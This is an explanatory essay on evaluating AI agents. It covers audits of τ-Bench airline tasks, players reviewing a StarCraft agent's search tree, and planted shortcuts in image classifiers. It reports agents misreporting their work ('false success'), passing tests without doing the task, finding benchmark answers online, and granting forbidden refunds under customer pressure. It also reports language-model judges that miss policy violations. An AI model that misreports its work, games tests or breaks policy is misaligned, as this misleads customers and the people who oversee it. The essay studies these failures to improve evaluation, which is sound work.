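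It is less clear how to repair the faulty tasks. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) judged the certificate rule ambiguous in τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. The policy tells the agent to offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling", which could be a strict condition or just the usual order of events. The agents generally took it as a condition and withheld the certificate, and only one of 24 runs passed across the two tasks that depend on this reading. Neither audit blames the agents, but Cao's attributes the failures to a badly written policy and the other to a wrong answer key. Rewriting the rule would settle every task that depends on it, whereas correcting the key would repair only one.

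### What the doubled score means

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average model reliably passed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so nearly all of the rise comes from dropping tasks that hardly any model passed reliably. Kirgis and colleagues instead describe the difference as capability that the flawed tasks had hidden.

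The evidence that the 25 dropped tasks were faulty is the specific error that the analysts documented in each one. The doubled score isn't evidence of this, because dropping 25 difficult but sound tasks could also have doubled it. The new score also doesn't establish how the models would do on repaired versions of the dropped tasks, which might be easier or harder than the 25 that remain.

Ordinary accuracy changed less. The *Benchmark* pages of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many agents on the same tests, give the accuracy of 13 agents on the original 50 tasks and on a cleaned set. The cleaned set has 26 tasks because HAL counts 24 as faulty rather than 25. The agents' average accuracy is about 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the cleaned set, which implies that they passed about a quarter of their attempts at the tasks HAL dropped. An agent with a one-in-four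 chance on each attempt would pass five in a row about once in a thousand tries, so such a task adds almost nothing to pass^5. Pass^5 is more informative about reliability than accuracy is, but it is also more sensitive to faults in the test.

### Two models with the same score

Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether a good score means that a model could do the job. Real customers will try to talk an agent into exceptions, but in only 13 of the 25 sound tasks is the simulated customer told to push for something the policy forbids. The researchers used a language-model judge to look for runs on these tasks in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. A run counted only if the policy clearly ruled out the request, the customer pressed for it, and the agent broke the policy to satisfy the customer, so a mistaken cancellation without any pressure did not count.

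Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The benchmark marks an improper refund as a failure because it changes the database, but it gives the same mark to an agent that forgets a step and leaves the customer no worse off. Pass^5 also hides how often the agent gave in, because with five runs per task, a model that gives in once gets the same zero for that task as one that gives in every time.

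An airline would want to know about this difference before choosing between the two models. Its size in practice is uncertain, because there were only 13 tasks and the customer was a language model following a script. Real customers may be less persistent on average, but some will tell each other which arguments work. Kirgis and colleagues predict that some models would degrade "catastrophically" with adversarial users, but a comparison on 13 simulated tasks is too little evidence for that. Both models are also well behind current ones.

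### Errors that raise the score

The search for faulty tasks started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the rubric excluded every run that had passed. This efficiently finds errors that lower scores, but it cannot find errors that raise them, such as a fault that makes a task look easy by giving most agents undeserved passes.

τ-Bench Airline has many such tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that does nothing at all, and it scored 38%. In many tasks the right response is to refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged, and an agent that never replies leaves it unchanged too. Because this agent behaves identically every time, its pass^5 is also 38%, far above the 20.8% that the 13 language models averaged. A second agent, which simply printed out all the data it could find, scored 40% because it also passed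 some tasks that require a particular piece of information.

The problem persisted in τ²-bench. *Veritas* (2026) identified 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, and an agent that does nothing earns full marks on 23 of them.

Correcting an answer key can even add to the problem. In the certificate example, Cuadron and colleagues changed the solution to looking up the customer's details and sending no certificate. An agent that follows the policy now passes, as it should, but so does an agent that does nothing.

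To find undeserved passes, somebody has to examine the runs that passed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did this for three models on the airline tasks and on a similar set of retail tasks. They used GPT-5 as a judge and gave it the policy, the answer information and the full transcript. A pass survived only if the agent met six requirements. It had to obey the policy, describe the policy correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. They call a pass that breaks any of these a corrupt success. The airline results were:

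| | Passed | Passed with no violation | Pass^4 | Pass^4 with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Across both sets of tasks, between 27% and 78% of a model's passes were corrupt. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 passed more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but excluding corrupt passes reversed their order (16% against 27%). The researchers checked all 131 airline passes classified as corrupt by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

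The six requirements are strict. An agent that misstates one rule loses its pass, as does one that issues a forbidden refund. Some of the violations may also be the benchmark's fault, because when a task's answer key breaks the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy too. Still, applying the requirements lowers the score substantially, whereas the other correction doubled pass^5. The 40.0% score therefore corrects for only one kind of error, and correcting for both could give a score above or below the original 20.8%.

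Neither correction addresses false success, in which the agent fails but tells the customer that it has done the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes this from corrupt success. The benchmark correctly marks a false success as a failure, but customers have no reason to check if they believe the agent.

### Three ways a pass rate misleads

This kind of log analysis looks for patterns across many runs, which is a different problem from finding the decisive step within one run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that people who rely on a pass rate make three inferences from it, any of which can be wrong: that the score reflects the agent's capability, that the capability will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy.

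An agent can pass a benchmark by getting the answer without doing the task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They used language models to search the logs of four of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a test of online research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's own answers, either in the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face or in a paper online. In the logs, they also found that an agent setup in τ-Bench's official code included real test tasks among its worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

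Scores can also understate capability. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, but an evaluator who saw only that they failed might have blamed the model for all of them.

The second inference fails when a passing result is not good enough for real use. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which a fix passes if it satisfies the project's tests. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They then scored other runs on how much of a known route each covered and how orderly its exploring, editing and testing were. They called a passing run that scored below a fixed cut-off a "lucky pass".

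Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were lucky. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate of the eight models, at 77.3%, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky. About half of those lucky passes were very short runs in which the agent never checked its fix.

The label covers very different runs. In 41 of the 122, the agent had made only a partial fix, which passed because the tests did not cover the rest of the problem. A user would want to know about these, but another 15 were valid solutions reached by an unusual route. Some signs of trial and error were rarer in lucky passes. Loops of backtracking appeared in 18% of them, compared with 48% of the highest-scoring passes, which tended to be longer runs. The study didn't test whether lucky fixes cause more trouble later. Kirgis and colleagues cite more direct evidence from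 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench fixes that pass.

The third inference is about safety, and checking it requires examining the failures as well as the passes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details while trying. In the flight-booking tasks, they found agents that paid with the wrong card. An airline could tolerate many refusals more easily than a few such payments.

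These three questions need different standards of evidence. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes takes a dangerous action, so Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to miss as few cases as possible and remove false alarms by hand. Measuring how much a behaviour affects the score requires labels with few misses and few false alarms. People should check those labels on runs that were not used to develop the rubric. The evaluator should also compare how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. If agents cheat almost only in runs that would fail anyway, cheating has done little to inflate the score.

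### Objections to reading logs

One response is that people should build better benchmarks. If τ-Bench had had correct answer keys, nobody would have needed the logs to find the errors. Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent will discover. This is convincing about shortcuts, but less so about wrong answer keys, which a careful reader could have caught in advance. Cao found 17 ambiguous points in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench by reading the text before looking at any runs.

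The logs still helped identify which of these points mattered. Five of them affected seven of the 50 airline tasks, and the retail ones affected none, because the retail tools blocked the disputed actions. GPT-5 was the strongest of the three models on the unaffected tasks. Its success rate was 32 percentage points lower on the affected ones, compared with about five points lower for each of the other models, so an aggregate score would have understated its lead.

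Repairs can also leave the underlying problem in place. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to the older tasks, and many of these corrections came from outside audits such as Amazon's. Cao counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected tasks, but the ambiguous policy did not change. For example, the policy does not specify whether a customer with a basic economy ticket, which does not allow flight changes, may upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. One revised task now permits this and another forbids it.

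A second objection is that outcomes are what matter. An agent that reaches the right result by an unexpected route has still succeeded, and evaluators can test safety separately. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over. The objection is strongest when the test checks everything the user cares about, and the airline benchmark falls far short of that. Its database can end up in the right state even if the agent has invented a rule or quoted a false price, and the customer may act on that information.

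The most serious objection is that the language models used as judges make mistakes of their own. Evaluators rely on them because nobody can read thousands of long logs, and running them several times over very long logs is also expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for extra runs. Their results partly support this, since the judges found nearly all the faulty tasks, but between a quarter and a third of the tasks they flagged were sound.

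Judges can do much worse on a broader question. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench and had a language model read each transcript and decide whether the agent had succeeded. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's score only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark could have been wrong in some of these cases, so two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. The judge passed at least ten of those 11, even when it was given the policy document.

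A stronger judge passed six of the 11. When it also had the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule with no language model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. However, the rule relies on the benchmark's answer information to determine whether a change was called for, so errors in that information can make the rule wrong. A real airline has no such information for its customers' requests.

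These results are compatible with the high precision that Cao and colleagues reported. Cao's judge had the answer information and a list of specific requirements, and a judge with high precision can still miss most violations. Kirgis and colleagues could correct their judges' mistakes because they had only 50 tasks and checked each one. A company with thousands of conversations a day could check the ones its judge flagged, but it would also have to sample the ones the judge passed, since a polite conversation among them may include a forbidden refund.

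## A StarCraft agent reviewed step by step by players

An agent that plans ahead can record its actions along with the futures it considered before each move and how promising it rated each one. Someone who knows the task can check those predictions and find faulty reasoning even behind a good move. In 2022, Khanna and colleagues tested whether people do this better when they follow a set procedure. They showed 65 strategy-game players the same display of a StarCraft agent's reasoning and asked them to find problems in it. About half also followed a procedure called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI).

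### An army debriefing, adapted for agents

The Oregon State University researchers had first tried to help people by giving them better explanations. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent choose which of four areas to attack in a simple game. At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the agent's choice and then saw it. One group also saw a map of the agent's attention, another saw bars for the rewards it expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better accounts of how the agent worked than the group that saw neither. In every group, success at predicting the agent's choices varied widely from one decision to the next, with no sign of improvement over time.

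StarCraft is much more complicated, and people also have trouble deciding where to look in it. *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Penney and colleagues in which experienced players evaluated a supposed StarCraft AI. The players tried to find out what was happening more than why it was happening, and they missed important events because there was so much to navigate. Dodge and Anderson's team came to think that people had to work out how the agent reasoned while also inventing a method for doing it, and decided to supply the method.

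AAR/AI adapts the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader restates the aims of the exercise and asks open questions about what happened. The group agrees on an account, discusses what went wrong and plans what to do differently. Hospitals, fire crews and transport services have since adopted versions of it, and Khanna and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found practical benefits. However, those studies are about people reviewing what people did, usually to do better next time, whereas in AAR/AI one person judges a machine that learns nothing from the review.

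Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, set out seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the situation and the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. Before a decision, the reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the decision and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer says why it happened, using the agent's explanation.
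6. The reviewer draws a lesson from the decision, such as what the agent should have done differently.
7. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. The researchers put the prediction before the decision so that reviewers would second-guess the agent instead of just going along with it.

### The game and the search tree

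The agent plays Tug-of-War, a game the researchers built inside StarCraft II. The battlefield has a top and a bottom lane, and each player has a base, called a nexus, at its end of each lane. Every round, a player receives 100 minerals to spend on buildings that produce troops, or on pylons, which raise its income in later rounds. Each troop building produces one unit per round, and the units march down their lane and fight without further orders. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy nexus. If all four nexuses are still standing after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest one loses.

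The agent decides what to buy with three learned functions:

- The action-ranking function gives a quick estimate of how good a purchase is in the current state of the game.
- The transition function $T(s, a, b)$ predicts the state one round after state $s$ if the agent buys $a$ and its opponent buys $b$.
- The evaluation function estimates how likely each possible ending of the game is from a given state. Adding up the endings in which the agent wins gives its chance of winning, $W(s)$.

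At each decision, the agent ranks the purchases it could make and keeps the best 20. For each of these, it keeps the opponent's ten most promising purchases. The transition function predicts the state that would follow each combination, and the agent then repeats the process from those states with fewer options. This produces a search tree that reaches two rounds into the future. The agent evaluates the states at the far end and works backwards by minimax, a method that assumes the opponent will make whichever purchase is worst for the agent. With $k$ rounds of lookahead, the value of a state is

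$$V_0(s) = W(s), \qquad V_k(s) = \max_a \min_b V_{k-1}\big(T(s, a, b)\big)$$

and the agent makes the purchase that gives the maximum for $k = 2$.

AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, also searches a tree, but it calculates the result of each move from the exact rules. The StarCraft agent has to learn what usually happens when two armies meet, so it might predict states that the rules forbid.

The explanation screen showed players part of this tree, covering five of the 20 purchases: the two the agent rated best, the two it rated worst and one from the middle. From left to right, it showed the current state, the agent's purchase and the opponent's expected purchase, a small picture of the predicted battlefield, and then the same again for the following round. The agent's chance of winning was at the right, with bars that divided the probability among eight endings. Each of the four nexuses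 could be destroyed or be the weakest after 40 rounds.

Players could check much of this against their knowledge of the game. Unlike highlighted pixels in a photograph, a predicted battlefield can be plainly impossible.

### Early trials with the tree

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues tested the review and the tree on two groups of students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI. The trials show what the students thought of the tree, but not how people search for faults without a procedure, because both groups answered the review questions throughout.

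In the first trial, 11 students used printed trees to review every third decision of a game, thinking aloud as they went. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, though some found them repetitive. Several students also read too much into the tree. They felt sure they knew the agent's long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's bottom nexus, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

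The second trial used an interactive display. Half of its 22 students could open the whole tree, while the other half saw only the possible purchases and a value for each. Students with the tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, including nine reports of faults. Students without it made 20, including four reports of faults, all of them disagreements about strategy, such as why the agent had left money unspent. Some students with the tree also caught false predictions, including one who noticed that the agent had wrongly predicted marines. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison. Still, a false prediction is clearer evidence of a fault than an objection to strategy, because good players can disagree about whether to save money.

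Many students hardly explored the tree. Of the 21 whose screen recordings were usable, ten only panned and zoomed, so they never saw more than the opening view.

In the 2022 experiment, Khanna and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the visible part of the tree in advance and making sure it contained evidence of every fault. Players could collapse parts of the view but could not open new branches. This was a sensible way to give everyone the same material, but it meant that players only had to recognise faults, without deciding which of hundreds of branches to open.

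### The ten faults

The researchers needed a list of known faults to score people against. They wrote scripts to find places where the agent's predictions broke the rules of the game, checked the results by hand and chose ten faults from two decisions. Five were in the transition function and five in the evaluation function.

In one transition fault, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two immortals in the bottom lane in the next round. The opponent had just bought its first building that produces immortals, and each building produces one unit per round, so the opponent could have at most one immortal. A player who knew the rules could find this fault from a single row of the display.

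Players could find one of the evaluation faults only by comparing rows. The agent evaluated two futures that differed only by one marine purchase, and estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in one and 0.1% in the other. An extra marine could not make that much difference, so at least one of the estimates had to be wrong.

Faults like these may or may not affect play. The agent picks the purchase with the highest value, so a state it wrongly rates as a certain win can decide its move. But if it underrates a purchase it would have rejected anyway, its move stays the same and the fault causes no failure. The experiment did not separate faults that change the agent's moves from faults that don't, though someone deciding whether to rely on the agent would care much more about the first kind.

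The faults were also easier to see than the agent's real ones, so the success rates are a poor guide to how many natural faults players would find. People in pilot sessions rarely found the subtler faults, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten by changing values in the tree, which apparently made them larger than the agent's own mistakes. In one predicted state, for example, they raised the number of the agent's marines in the top lane to 21, although it had only four buildings to produce them. Without such changes, nearly everyone might have scored close to zero, and the researchers could not have compared the groups.

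### What the two groups did

All 65 players had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games, and none had taken a class in AI or machine learning. The researchers assigned players by coin flip, 33 to the review group and 32 to the comparison group. Sessions lasted about two hours over Zoom, including a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers told everyone that the agent would lose the game, and that anything they thought was a problem counted as one. Players then spent 10 to 40 minutes on each of the two decisions.

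The comparison group followed parts of the review procedure too:

| | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on the game and the agent's goal | yes | yes |
| Prediction before each decision | yes | yes |
| Questions after the decision | what happened, why, and what should change | what happened |
| Details for each reported problem | location, what is wrong, why, what should change, and an optional label | location, severity and a description |
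| Order of work | finish one row of the tree before starting another | any order |

The experiment therefore tested the later steps of the review, together with labels and a forced order. It did not compare the whole procedure with unguided search, a comparison that might have shown a larger difference.

For each of the ten faults, a player could earn one point for marking the right location and up to one more for describing the fault correctly. If a player earned $P$ points and submitted $N$ reports, then

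$$\text{recall} = \frac{P}{20}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{P}{2N}$$

Reporting the same fault twice earned nothing extra but still added to $N$. The averages were:

| | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per player | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |
| Recall on transition faults | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall on evaluation faults | 0.208 | 0.075 |

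The difference in recall is large, at 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in precision is about half a standard deviation, and the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.046). When the researchers analysed the two types of fault separately, the review group still had significantly higher recall on each, but the differences in precision were no longer significant. For each of the ten faults, a larger share of the review group than of the other group found it.

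Both groups did badly in absolute terms. On average, players in the review group earned credit equivalent to finding 2.3 of the ten faults, and players in the comparison group earned the equivalent of 0.8. Khanna and colleagues think two hours was probably too short for the task.

Precision was low, but many of the reports counted as wrong may have been reasonable. The researchers had told players to report whatever they considered a problem, yet they counted a report as correct only if it matched one of the ten listed faults. Players who noticed another genuine mistake, or who objected to the agent's strategy, therefore scored lower on precision.

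### Three times as many, not six

The paper's abstract describes players in the review group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. This figure is an average odds ratio of 5.9, and an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. Suppose that 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault. The first group is four times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is

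$$\frac{0.4/0.6}{0.1/0.9} = 6$$

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare in both groups. Average recall was 0.233 in the review group and 0.080 in the comparison group, so the review group found about three times as much. The odds ratio for those two averages is only about 3.5. Averaging the odds ratios of individual faults can give a higher figure because the ratio becomes very large for any fault that hardly anyone in the comparison group found.

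There was one fault that nobody in the comparison group found, so its odds ratio is undefined. If the paper numbers the faults consistently, this was the only fault that the researchers had not exaggerated. That would hint that the procedure helps with natural faults too, but a single fault is very little evidence.

### More reports and better reports

Some of the gain in recall came from submitting more reports. Under the scoring rules, a player's recall equals precision times the number of reports, divided by ten. If players in the comparison group had submitted 13.2 reports each at their usual precision of 0.116, their recall would have been about 0.15, roughly halfway from their actual 0.080 to the review group's 0.233. The rest of the gain came from higher precision. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and it probably overstates the effect of reporting more, since it assumes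 that extra reports would have been as accurate as the first ones.

It is harder to tell why the review group reported more. Its members also spent significantly longer on both decisions. The comparison group could have taken more time but chose not to, so the procedure arguably got people to keep looking. But a much simpler instruction, such as "check every row before finishing", might have had the same effect. Testing this would require a comparison group that spends as long on the task and follows only that instruction.

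The forced order may also have mattered, since players had to finish one row before moving to the next. The questions about why something was wrong and how to change it may have mattered too, because they push people to explain the problem to themselves. The experiment cannot separate these effects. The extra questions could also have raised the scores by giving the researchers three answers in which to find a correct description instead of one.

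Players did not clearly find the longer review more demanding. On a standard workload questionnaire, the two groups gave similar answers about mental effort, time pressure and frustration. However, 14 of the 65 players did not complete the questionnaire, and only a fairly large difference would show up among the rest.

### Labels that name a kind of fault

Players in the review group could write their own label for each problem. Some labels only numbered the problems or gave their position, such as "problem2" or "first row". Others named a concept from the game ("nexus health"), a concept from AI ("bad prediction") or a counting error ("battlefield counting issues").

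A label that names what is wrong can help someone get from a single fault to a class of bugs. One player noticed that the enemy's bottom nexus was badly damaged in one predicted state and fully healthy in the next, which is impossible because a nexus cannot heal. The player labelled the problem "Nexus health", and could then check for it in every other row. A label like "first row" is less useful for this because it only identifies a place the player has already looked.

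Khanna and colleagues sorted the labels into categories and compared the use of each category with players' scores. The correlation was 0.54 for labels that named AI concepts, 0.50 for counting errors and 0.46 for game concepts. Each of these categories accounts for about 21% to 29% of the variation in scores. The other categories had small negative correlations, so players did not score higher just because they wrote more labels of any kind.

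Players' reports suggest some of the methods behind the useful labels. One player counted nine marines in total but only six on the predicted battlefield. Another saw that the agent planned to add a baneling while its opponent saved money, yet its chance of winning stayed at 98%. A third player's click record shows that they went through the tree one level at a time, stopping to explore any branch that looked wrong. These players checked the agent's reasoning step by step.

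These results do not establish that labels help. Only the review group could use them, so the correlations compare players within that group, and understanding a fault could easily be what led players to write useful labels. Someone who understands that the agent has miscounted marines will find it easier to write "counting issues" than someone who only senses that something is off. The three correlations also overlap, because about half of the labels that named game concepts also fell into one of the other two useful categories. A proper test would assign some players to write descriptive labels and others to write none.

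The labels would also need to be checked on new cases. A label such as "nexus health" is a start toward a hypothesis about when the agent fails, but players were not asked to predict where else it would make the same mistake. All ten faults came from two decisions in a single game.

### From finding faults to relying on the agent

AAR/AI is meant to help people decide when to let an agent act for them. In the trial with printed trees, which used the original version, reviewers said after each round of questions whether they would let the agent make these decisions for them, and whether they would let it make this category of decision. The researchers dropped both questions from the interactive trial, and the questions in the 2022 experiment covered only what happened, why, and what should change.

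As a result, the experiment provides no evidence about appropriate reliance. Knowing about a fault helps people decide when to rely on the agent only if they can tell when the fault will matter. A player who discovers that the agent miscounts immortals might sensibly overrule it in rounds with many immortals, but would first need to know whether the miscounting leads to bad purchases. Finding only some of the faults is also risky, because someone who has found two problems in a long review may conclude that the rest of the reasoning is sound.

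### Extensions and related experiments

There appears to be no published replication of the 2022 comparison. The group's later work extends the procedure to larger questions but does not test it against an alternative. In *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021) divided the review into three levels, so that a person can examine a whole game, then a decision within it, then the explanation of that decision. They illustrated the design with a worked scenario.

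Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, had ten people review whole games and rank six agents from best to worst. The agents played a version of noughts and crosses on a nine-by-four board, where a player needs four in a row. The researchers made the five weaker agents by adding random noise to the best agent's neural network, and ran a large tournament to establish the true order. Two people ranked all six correctly. On average, people placed about three agents correctly, compared with one by guessing. Seven placed the best agent correctly, and seven placed the worst correctly, but the agents in the middle were much harder to tell apart. Everyone used the review procedure, so the study doesn't show how much it helped.

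Other researchers have tested whether people find faults better when they can choose what to look at. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a tool that lets a person specify a situation and watch clips of an agent in it. In its experiment, 13 people with some training in AI looked for a planted fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until a particular event, such as being in a certain lane below another car, and then changed its behaviour, for instance by trying to hit other cars. Eight people used the tool, and five watched an automatic selection of clips. According to *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later account of the work, the people who used the tool did clearly better. The others mostly chose whichever trigger they had seen most often. A person who suspects a trigger can use the tool to look for clips in which it occurs but the agent still drives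 normally, which would show that the suspicion was wrong. With only 13 people, though, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

An explanation that people can follow may make them more confident without making them more accurate, which is a problem for someone who has to decide when to overrule an agent. In the user study in *ACTER* (2024), non-experts saw a driving agent crash, along with an explanation of how a different earlier action would have prevented it. A comparison group learned which action to change but not what to change it to. On new crashes without explanations, the two groups identified the right action about equally often, in 42.6% and 42.2% of cases, but the group that had seen the fuller explanations was significantly more confident.

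Similar explanations did help in another experiment. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues of an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship's position. After people saw altered game screens that would have changed the agent's action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. That agent had one permanent blind spot, which may be easier to recognise than which action led to each of several crashes.

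Newer tools let people ask about an agent's behavior in ordinary language. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, built one for teams of a person and an AI agent in Minecraft. After a mission, the person can replay it from either side's viewpoint and ask GPT-4 what the agent saw and did. This is much easier than reading a search tree, but it adds another possible source of error. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate. A reviewer who finds a mistake in such an answer has to work out whether it came from the agent or from the model describing it.

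Rachum and colleagues propose to replace the human reviewer with a language-model coding agent. In their planned benchmark, the coding agent would receive a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, and try to repair the broken agent. The faults include a temperature sensor that reads five degrees too high and a traffic controller trained only on quiet periods. The score would compare the repaired agent's performance with what the coding agent achieves without an explanation method. This would make it easy to compare many methods on the same faults, and it would measure something that developers care about. As of August 2026, the researchers had published the design but no results. The benchmark would also leave open the question that AAR/AI began with, because a coding agent can repair a controller by retraining it without ever stating what was wrong. A person who has to use the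 unrepaired controller needs to know what is wrong with it.

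## Image classifiers with planted shortcuts: do explanations reveal them?

The StarCraft players could spot impossible predictions because they knew the rules of the game. An image classifier gives people much less to check, just a label that can be right for a bad reason. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for each X-ray. Scanner type is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Such a model can do well for years and then fail when a hospital replaces its scanners.

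Developers often hope that explanations will reveal these shortcuts. In a well-known demonstration from 2016, an explanation method showed that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations also help people who don't suspect a particular shortcut and so don't know where to look.

### Planting a shortcut

To find out whether people can detect a shortcut, researchers need a model that they know uses one. Adebayo and colleagues made such models by altering the training images. In one task, a model classified X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone maturity, from infancy to post-puberty. The researchers added a hospital tag only to the training images of the pre-puberty stage. For other models, they used a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs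 of ten dog breeds.

A model trained on such images might still ignore the tag, so the researchers measured how much it relied on it. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for image $x$, let $x + c$ be the same image with signal $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that carried the signal in training. Then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a model puts 160 clean X-rays in stages other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 144 of them to pre-puberty, its spurious score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

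The score measures how often the tag makes the model wrongly predict pre-puberty. It does not measure the other kind of error a shortcut can cause, in which the model misses pre-puberty children whose X-rays have no tag.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss both. An earlier paper, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), placed every bird in a set of photographs against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A model trained on these images was right on 97% of test images with the same pairing, and also on 97% of images that showed only sky or bamboo, with no animal. A model trained on the original photographs got 94% on its own test. The shortcut model scored slightly higher because its test set contained the same artefact as its training set. It would probably fail on birds in front of bamboo, but the test contained none.

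### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives every pixel a relevance score and displays the scores as a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, $|\partial F_j / \partial x_i|$, which measures how much the model's score for class $j$ would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive contributions when calculating the gradient.

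Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV, a concept activation method. A person chooses a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and collects images that contain it. TCAV then trains a simple classifier to separate the model's internal activations on those images from its activations on others. This gives a direction in activation space that represents the concept. TCAV measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to movement in that direction.

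The other approach ranks the training examples by their influence on a particular prediction. It estimates how much the model's error on a test image would change if the model were retrained with more weight on a given training image. A reviewer who sees that the most influential images all have a hospital tag has good reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag.

Each method depends on the reviewer choosing the right thing to examine. A heat map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag, TCAV covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test, and a ranking for an untagged image may contain nothing suspicious.

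### Checking the explanations against the known shortcut

Because the researchers knew what each model relied on, they could check the explanations without involving people. On a tagged image, the ideal heat map for a shortcut model highlights only the tag. They compared real heat maps with this ideal using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for dog breeds were:

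| Method | Shortcut model, tag | Sound model, tag | Shortcut model, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

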